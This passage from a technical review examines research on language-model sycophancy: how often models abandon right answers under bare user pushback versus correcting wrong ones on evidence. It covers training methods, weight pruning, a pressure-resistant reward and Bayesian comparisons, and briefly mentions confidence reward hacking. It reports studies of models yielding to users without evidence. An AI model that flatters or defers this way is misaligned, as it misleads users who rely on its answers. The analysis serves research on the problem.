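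The researchers also use the probe to change the model's replies, with a method called ConfChat that scores each candidate token by a mix of its probability and the probe's confidence. From the second turn on, it adds the token's first-turn score, if the token was a candidate then. ConfChat kept accuracy steadier under persuasion than a prompt that warned the model about misleading users. It also favours the first answer whatever the user says, so a sound objection has to overcome the same bonus as an empty one.

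### Confidence in a debate

In a debate between models, the other side's confidence can indicate how strong a challenge is. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, train copies of one model to state their confidence and to take account of each other's. Each copy answers a question and rates its certainty from 0 to 10. It then sees every copy's answer and rating, its own included, and answers again. After the last round, the majority answer wins. The reward for each answer is

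λ₁ × z + λ₂ × (a logarithmic score of the rating),

where z is 1 if the answer is right. This is the combination that Tan and colleagues found open to confidence reward hacking if the logarithmic part has too much weight.

Zhu and colleagues explain why ratings should help with a simplified model of debate. Each copy holds A counts spread over the possible answers and gives the right one with probability p, so the right answer has pA counts. It then adds one count for each of the N answers it sees. On average, Np of these are right, so its new belief in the right answer is

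(pA + Np) / (A + N) = p.

Debate without ratings therefore changes nothing on average. If each answer instead counts in proportion to its rating, and ratings average u for right answers and v for wrong ones, then with many copies the weighting multiplies the odds on the right answer by about u/v. For example, if p is 0.60, u is 8 and v is 5, the belief in the right answer rises to 0.71.

This result seems to conflict with the Martingale Score of He and colleagues, who count a predictable change in belief as a fault, but the two differ in what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a bird was a crow and is about to learn whether it was in a flock. She expects her probability to stay at 0.80 on average. An observer who already knows that the bird was a crow expects that probability to rise to 0.83 on average, and one who knows that it was a rook expects it to fall to 0.70. Evidence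 therefore moves a rational person toward the truth on average, but she cannot predict the direction herself.

Weighting answers in proportion to their confidence ratings does not follow Bayes' rule. On a question with two options, an opponent who is right 90% of the time gives evidence of 9 to 1, or 9.5 decibans, and one who is right 60% of the time gives 1.8 decibans. The stronger opponent should therefore get more than five times the weight, but weighting by confidence gives it only 1.5 times as much. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so several that agree should get less weight than the sum of their individual weights.

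The trained copies can learn a better rule than the one in the simplified model, and the reward favors doing so. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and a simple majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions. Their methods also start each debate with a more varied set of answers, so the gain can't all be attributed to the confidence training. The results measure final accuracy, which can improve even if the copies adjust too much or too little when a confident opponent disagrees.

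### The missing experiment

None of these experiments based its reward on how much a model changed its confidence after a user's challenge of graded strength. Each has some of the parts that such an experiment would need.

| Experiment | What training scored | Source of new evidence | Graded strength | Model's earlier answer in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | One answer and its confidence | None | No | No |
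| Igoe and colleagues | The probability of a fixed claim | Experimental results | By relevance | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | A probe's confidence in the current answer, at each turn | Persuasive messages | No | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Each revised answer and its confidence | Copies of the same model | By stated confidence | Yes |

Igoe and colleagues could check their models' shifts because the claim stayed fixed and thousands of updates came with known outcomes. The most important gap in these studies is that none includes a comparable set of disputes. Such a set would need users who object to both right and wrong answers for reasons of varying quality. It would also need the model's probability for its first answer at every turn, even after the model has switched to another answer.

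With such data, a trainer might not need to reward the shift. Scoring each probability moved Qwen3's slope from 0.13 to 0.89 on lists of results. But the model had no earlier answer to defend on those lists, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence rose by about 21 points when it could see its own answer. Training on the outcomes of disputes should counteract this effect, because the effect makes the probabilities less accurate. An average slope that leaves out the unchanged probabilities could not show whether the shifts would then be proportional for both weak and strong objections.

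## Intervention experiments: does less capitulation mean more stubbornness?

Some researchers have tried to make models resist unsupported challenges and then checked whether the same models still accept good evidence. Most of their tests count changed answers or compare positions, so they rarely show whether a model changed its confidence by the right amount. They do show how training a model to resist unsupported challenges affects its response to good evidence.

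### Training on pressure, on evidence and on both

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* sends the model one message after its first answer. If that answer was right, the user suggests a wrong one and adds "Are you sure?" The *yielding rate* is the share of right answers that the model then abandons. If the first answer was wrong, the message is a reference note supporting the right answer, and the *updating rate* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects. In a variant, the user presents the note's content as their own belief.

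The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), facts about obscure subjects (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). Before any training, the average yielding rate was 71% for Llama-3.1 8B, 74% for Llama-3.2 3B, 50% for Gemma 3 4B and 17% for Qwen3 8B. Average updating rates were between 54% and 64%, but fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the same evidence was presented as the user's own belief. The models therefore gave too much weight to users who offered no evidence, and discounted evidence when it came from a user.

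The researchers then trained each model with direct preference optimization, the method behind BayesDPO. The preferred response keeps a right answer under pressure in one set of example pairs and corrects a wrong answer after the model reads evidence in another. A joint set combines the two. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions, in percentage points.

| Questions | Training set | Yielding | Updating on a note | Updating on a user's belief |
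|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | Pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| PopQA | Pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Evidence | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| PopQA | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| AQuA | Pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Evidence | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| AQuA | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

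On EX-FEVER, training against pressure reduced updating by more than it reduced yielding. Part of the drop in updating may be an artefact of the questions. A true-or-false claim has only two answers, so a model that abandons a wrong answer always switches to the right one, and a model that reversed itself after every message would score 100% on both yielding and updating. Before this training, Llama-3.1 yielded on 91% of the EX-FEVER questions that the researchers used to build the training data, and it corrected 80% of its wrong answers there. Some of those corrections were probably indiscriminate reversals. The researchers could have measured how many by sending a bare challenge after wrong answers.

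Joint training removed the damage on EX-FEVER. It improved all three measures in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and made at least one worse in the other seven. On AQuA, it made Llama-3.1 more likely to change its answer after either kind of message. Three of the seven mixed results came from Qwen3, which seldom yielded before training and so had little room to improve. Pressure-only training did worse. It reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations, but also reduced updating in nine of those 12. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced a similar pattern.

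Their count treats any worsening as a trade-off, however small. Joint training on EX-FEVER reduced Gemma's yielding by 15.4 points, but it counts as a trade-off because one updating rate fell by 0.5 points, or about two questions. A loss of 53.7 points is far larger than such noise. Other results don't look like trade-offs. Pressure-only training improved every measure for Llama-3.1 on PopQA, and it raised Qwen3's yielding on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points.

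The mix of examples also differed between models, because the researchers built the pairs from each model's own earlier behaviour. Llama-3.1's joint set had 336 pressure pairs and 875 evidence pairs, while Qwen3's had 1,006 and 786. As with outcome scoring, the choice of training disputes affects how much weight a model learns to give a challenge, and here the mix didn't depend on how often real users are right. Every note in the test also supported the correct answer, so a model that believed anything labelled a reference note would have done very well.

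### A claim from a user and a claim from a better source

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same link in frontier models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and added a statement supporting a plausible wrong answer. They described the statement's source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

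Adopting the source's answer is often rational. Many MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. On these, a source that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly is 81 times as likely to name an option when that option is right as when some other option is. A model that assigns probability 0.95 to its own answer and 0.02 to the named option should therefore switch. Even for a source that is right 20% of the time, the ratio is 2.25. The source in these tests was always wrong, whatever track record the prompt gave it, but the model could not know that.

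A desire for approval doesn't seem to drive models to adopt a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief moved them by about the same amount in both cases. Models did, however, follow a bare claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Atwell and colleagues measured the same kind of gap in log-odds.

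To test whether models that resist users also resist everyone else, the researchers added questions that each model had got wrong, paired with statements supporting the right answer. These questions made up half of the new set. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored most of the good corrections.

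As Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, that comparison between models could simply reflect confidence, since a model that is surer of its answers should move less, whoever objects. They therefore also changed the behaviour of single models, using instructions not to defer to users and, in open models, activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. The drop in adoption of the user's claims correlated with the drop in adoption of the source's claims at 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones. The two drops go together but need not be equally large, since a mitigation that always reduced useful updating by a tenth as much as it reduced sycophancy would still produce a perfect correlation.

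### A graded look at the same trade-off

Their last experiment edited the weights of two open models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's tendency to give in to a user. They left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked of the rest, out of billions. Llama then changed its answer under user influence in 37.5% of cases, down from 57.4%, and its general abilities changed little. It also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had not used examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

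Measured by flips, this is a loss of useful updating. But Shapira and colleagues also measured the shift in log-odds of the suggested answer, so we can compare the shifts with how large they should have been. The table covers cases in which Llama was right and the message named a wrong answer. The last row shows the calculated shifts for a four-option question, assuming users are right 60% of the time, the source is right 90% of the time, and errors fall evenly on the other options. All shifts are in decibans, assuming the paper used natural logarithms.

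| | User's bare claim | Reliable source's claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, original | 24.3 | 28.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1, pruned | 15.8 | 16.9 | 1.1 |
| Proportional | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.8 |

The original model treated "I believe the answer is B" as if it came from someone who is right 99% of the time, and it overreacted to the reliable source by a factor of about two. Pruning brought the reliable source's influence close to its proper size, so much of the apparent loss of updating was a correction of this overreaction. But pruning also nearly erased the difference between the two speakers' influence (last column), which was already smaller in the original model than it would be in a proportional one.

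The calculation is rough. The reliable sources included several experts who agree, and their joint opinion should count for more than 14.3 decibans. The shifts also come from token probabilities, which can be extreme. Qwen2.5 moved 71 decibans on a user's bare claim, a more than ten-million-fold change in the odds, which no reasonable standard would justify.

### What shared components imply

The pruning result suggests that the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the chosen weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen2.5 matched the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection on new examples gave 85% and 70%, and a selection based on plain factual recall gave about 1%. The overlap is therefore far larger than for factual recall, but a little under half of the overlap between the two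 sycophancy selections.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports a larger overlap among neurons and attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. The researchers estimated how much each one's change in activity after the user's message altered the log-odds of the right answer against a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, the 50 most influential neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating shared 32 to 45, depending on the model, and the same comparison for attention heads gave 26 to 35. Across all four question sets, the neuron overlap was 38% to 90%, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. The average change in the model's internal state also pointed in a similar direction in both cases, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 would mean the same direction).

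These neurons do affect the answers. On PopQA, copying the activity of the top 5,000 from a run with the message into a run without it reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift. But the neurons were ranked by the absolute size of their effects, so a neuron could appear in both lists while pushing in opposite directions. In three of the four models, many of these neurons were in the final layer, where we would expect to find parts that help write out any answer. The direction comparison is weaker still, because both directions measure the difference between receiving a follow-up message and receiving none, so any two follow-ups would probably show some similarity.

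Even a good reasoner would need to share some parts across updates. Bayes' rule treats every message the same way, and only the likelihood ratio depends on who is speaking and what they offer. A model could use the same parts each time it reads a claim, finds the answer the claim bears on and revises that answer. Removing those parts would weaken every update, as pruning did. To be selective, training would have to change only how the model sets the likelihood ratio.

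Attempts to do something similar without training have had small effects. The neuron comparison paper steered each model along the yielding and updating directions after subtracting from each direction the part it shared with the other. It counted a setting as selective if both updating rates rose and yielding did not. The subtraction increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. Llama-3.1's best setting reduced yielding by 9.4 percentage points and raised the two updating rates by 4.5 and 1.5 points. On about 120 test questions, that means the model abandoned five fewer right answers and corrected three more wrong answers on one updating measure and one more on the other.

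### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

Joint training uses one signal for two purposes, whereas *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward. The paper defines *pressure independence* as giving the same distribution of responses with and without a user's assertion, and *evidence responsiveness* as responding differently when the evidence in the prompt supports the other side. It calls a model that fails either condition sycophantic, so the term also covers stubbornness.

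The training data contain 800 groups of prompts about mathematics, physics, and matters of opinion such as politics. One group is about whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One version of the prompt includes a Finnish trial in which recipients stayed in work, and the other includes an estimate that such schemes cut labour supply by 10% to 15%. The user, presented as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate, then claims that a basic income would reduce poverty. The user always takes the same side, so the evidence contradicts the user in half the prompts.

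The reward compares each response with b, the model's response to the same evidence when no user has expressed an opinion. A classifier estimates whether one text contradicts another or implies it. The reward has five terms:

- pressure resistance: 1 minus the probability that b contradicts the response
- context fidelity: the probability that b implies the response
- position consistency: the probability that b implies the response minus the probability that b contradicts it, counted only when the evidence opposes the user
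- an agreement penalty: one point for hedging, plus the probability that the user's opinion implies the response
- correctness: the context fidelity formula again, as extra weight in mathematics and physics

Because b changes with the evidence, a model cannot get the full reward by ignoring what it reads. If the evidence is against basic income, b is too, and a response that still favors basic income loses points on the first three terms.

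Each model first learned to reproduce responses written without pressure, then underwent reinforcement learning that sampled four responses per prompt and gave the better ones higher reward. Averaged over seven models, the share of responses under pressure that kept the position of b rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on questions of opinion. The models had little room to improve. The most relevant increase was for Llama-3.1, from 89.7% to 95.8%, on questions of opinion where the evidence opposed the user. On a separate test with a kind of pressure absent from training, five models accepted a user's wrong suggestion 16 to 17 points less often.

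Removing one reward term at a time gives the best evidence that the terms act on different behaviours. Without the pressure term, Llama-3.1's drift under pressure rose from 0.031 to 0.155, while the contrast between its responses to opposite evidence barely changed. Without the position term, the contrast fell from 0.42 to 0.24 and the drift barely changed.

However, the measure of that contrast is unreliable. The main text defines it as an average probability of contradiction, which cannot be negative, but one table lists it as −0.78. An appendix describes it as a correlation with the level of pressure, on which a perfectly resistant model scores zero. The trained Llama-3.1's scores on factual and opinion questions also match to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The main support for the claim that models still responded to evidence after training is therefore how often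 they kept to evidence that opposed the user.

The reward also conflicts with proportional updating in ways that better measurement would not fix. It favors no shift when an economist gives an opinion on economics, though an expert's view is evidence. It penalizes agreement with the user even when the evidence in the prompt supports the user. It also counts phrases such as "the evidence is mixed" as failures, so a model that correctly moved from 0.80 to 0.57 and said so in words would lose a point for hedging.

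### What a proportional model would score

A model that updates proportionally would not get a perfect score for resisting pressure on any of these tests, because that requires never giving up a right answer in response to a bare claim. For example, a calibrated model whose confidence on two-option questions is spread evenly between 0.50 and 1.00 is right 75% of the time. When someone who is right 60% of the time disagrees, the model should switch whenever its confidence is below 0.60. The table shows how often it would switch for speakers of different reliability.

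| Speaker is right | Gives up right answers | Corrects wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% of the time | 15% | 36% | 25% |
| 75% of the time | 42% | 75% | 58% |
| 90% of the time | 75% | 96% | 85% |

If users are right 60% of the time and a reference note is as reliable as the speaker in the last row, this model has a yielding rate of 15% and an updating rate of 96%. A trainer could only push the yielding rate to zero by making the model stubborn or overconfident on the questions it is least sure of. If the model saw only false claims from a 90% reliable source, it would abandon three quarters of its right answers, and each switch would be justified by the information it had.

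The average column corresponds to the mixed set on which Shapira and colleagues compared the Claude models, where half the first answers were wrong. The proportional model would follow users 25% of the time and a 90% reliable source 85% of the time. Opus 5 followed users 21% of the time, which is close, but followed sources only 27% of the time, which is far too low. Sonnet 5 was closer on sources, at 98%, but followed users 78% of the time, which is far too high. A sycophancy score alone would not show that the two models have different faults. The comparison is loose, because the real questions had more options and frontier models are often much more confident than the hypothetical proportional model. If Opus 5 had good reason to be 99% confident in most of its answers, few sources should have changed them.

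### What a graded reward would change

The preference pairs used to train Llama-3.1 depended on whether its first answer was right and on the kind of message, but not on its confidence. A model can satisfy pairs that contain only pressure without learning anything about evidence. Suppose it gives "crow" a probability of 0.80, or 6 decibans, and "Are you sure?" lowers that by 7 decibans while a description of the bird's bill lowers it by 14. If training cuts every shift to 40% of its size, the drops become 2.8 and 5.6 decibans, and the model keeps its answer both times. It now resists the pressure, but it also keeps its answer when the evidence should change it.

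Scaling down every reaction by the same factor does not eliminate a penalty on the gap between the shift and the weight of evidence. The warranted shifts are 0.4 decibans for the bare challenge and 9 for the bill, so the model would have to cut its reaction to the challenge to about 6% of its original size and its reaction to the bill to about 64%. Some penalty remains until the model treats the messages differently.

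Joint preference pairs already rule out the simplest shortcut, which is to shrink every update, because a model that does this fails the pairs containing evidence. A graded reward also specifies how far confidence should move. But if the model can't distinguish "Are you sure?" from a sound argument, the best it can do under any reward is to make the same compromise shift for both, so the trade-off between capitulation and stubbornness remains.

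Models already pick up some of the difference, as Sonnet 5's 78% and 98% show. Joint training also suggests that separation is possible, since 1,200 to 1,800 pairs per model improved both behaviours in more than half of the combinations. Ibis0 came close to proportional shifts on lists of experimental results, though without a user in the conversation. With BayesSFT, however, the model learned to treat users and strangers alike mostly by trusting strangers more, even though its training targets were probabilities.

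Distinguishing a real reason from an apparent one is harder. Shapira and colleagues tested challenges such as a claim that an option "is supported by eliminating the alternatives", without showing any elimination. Qwen2.5 gave in to ordinary pushback after its answer 38% of the time and to these empty reasons 72% of the time. Pruning reduced the second figure only to 46%. Such a message offers almost no more evidence than a bare challenge, but a judge that scored arguments by how they sound might treat it as a real argument. A graded reward based on those scores would teach the model to give in to it.
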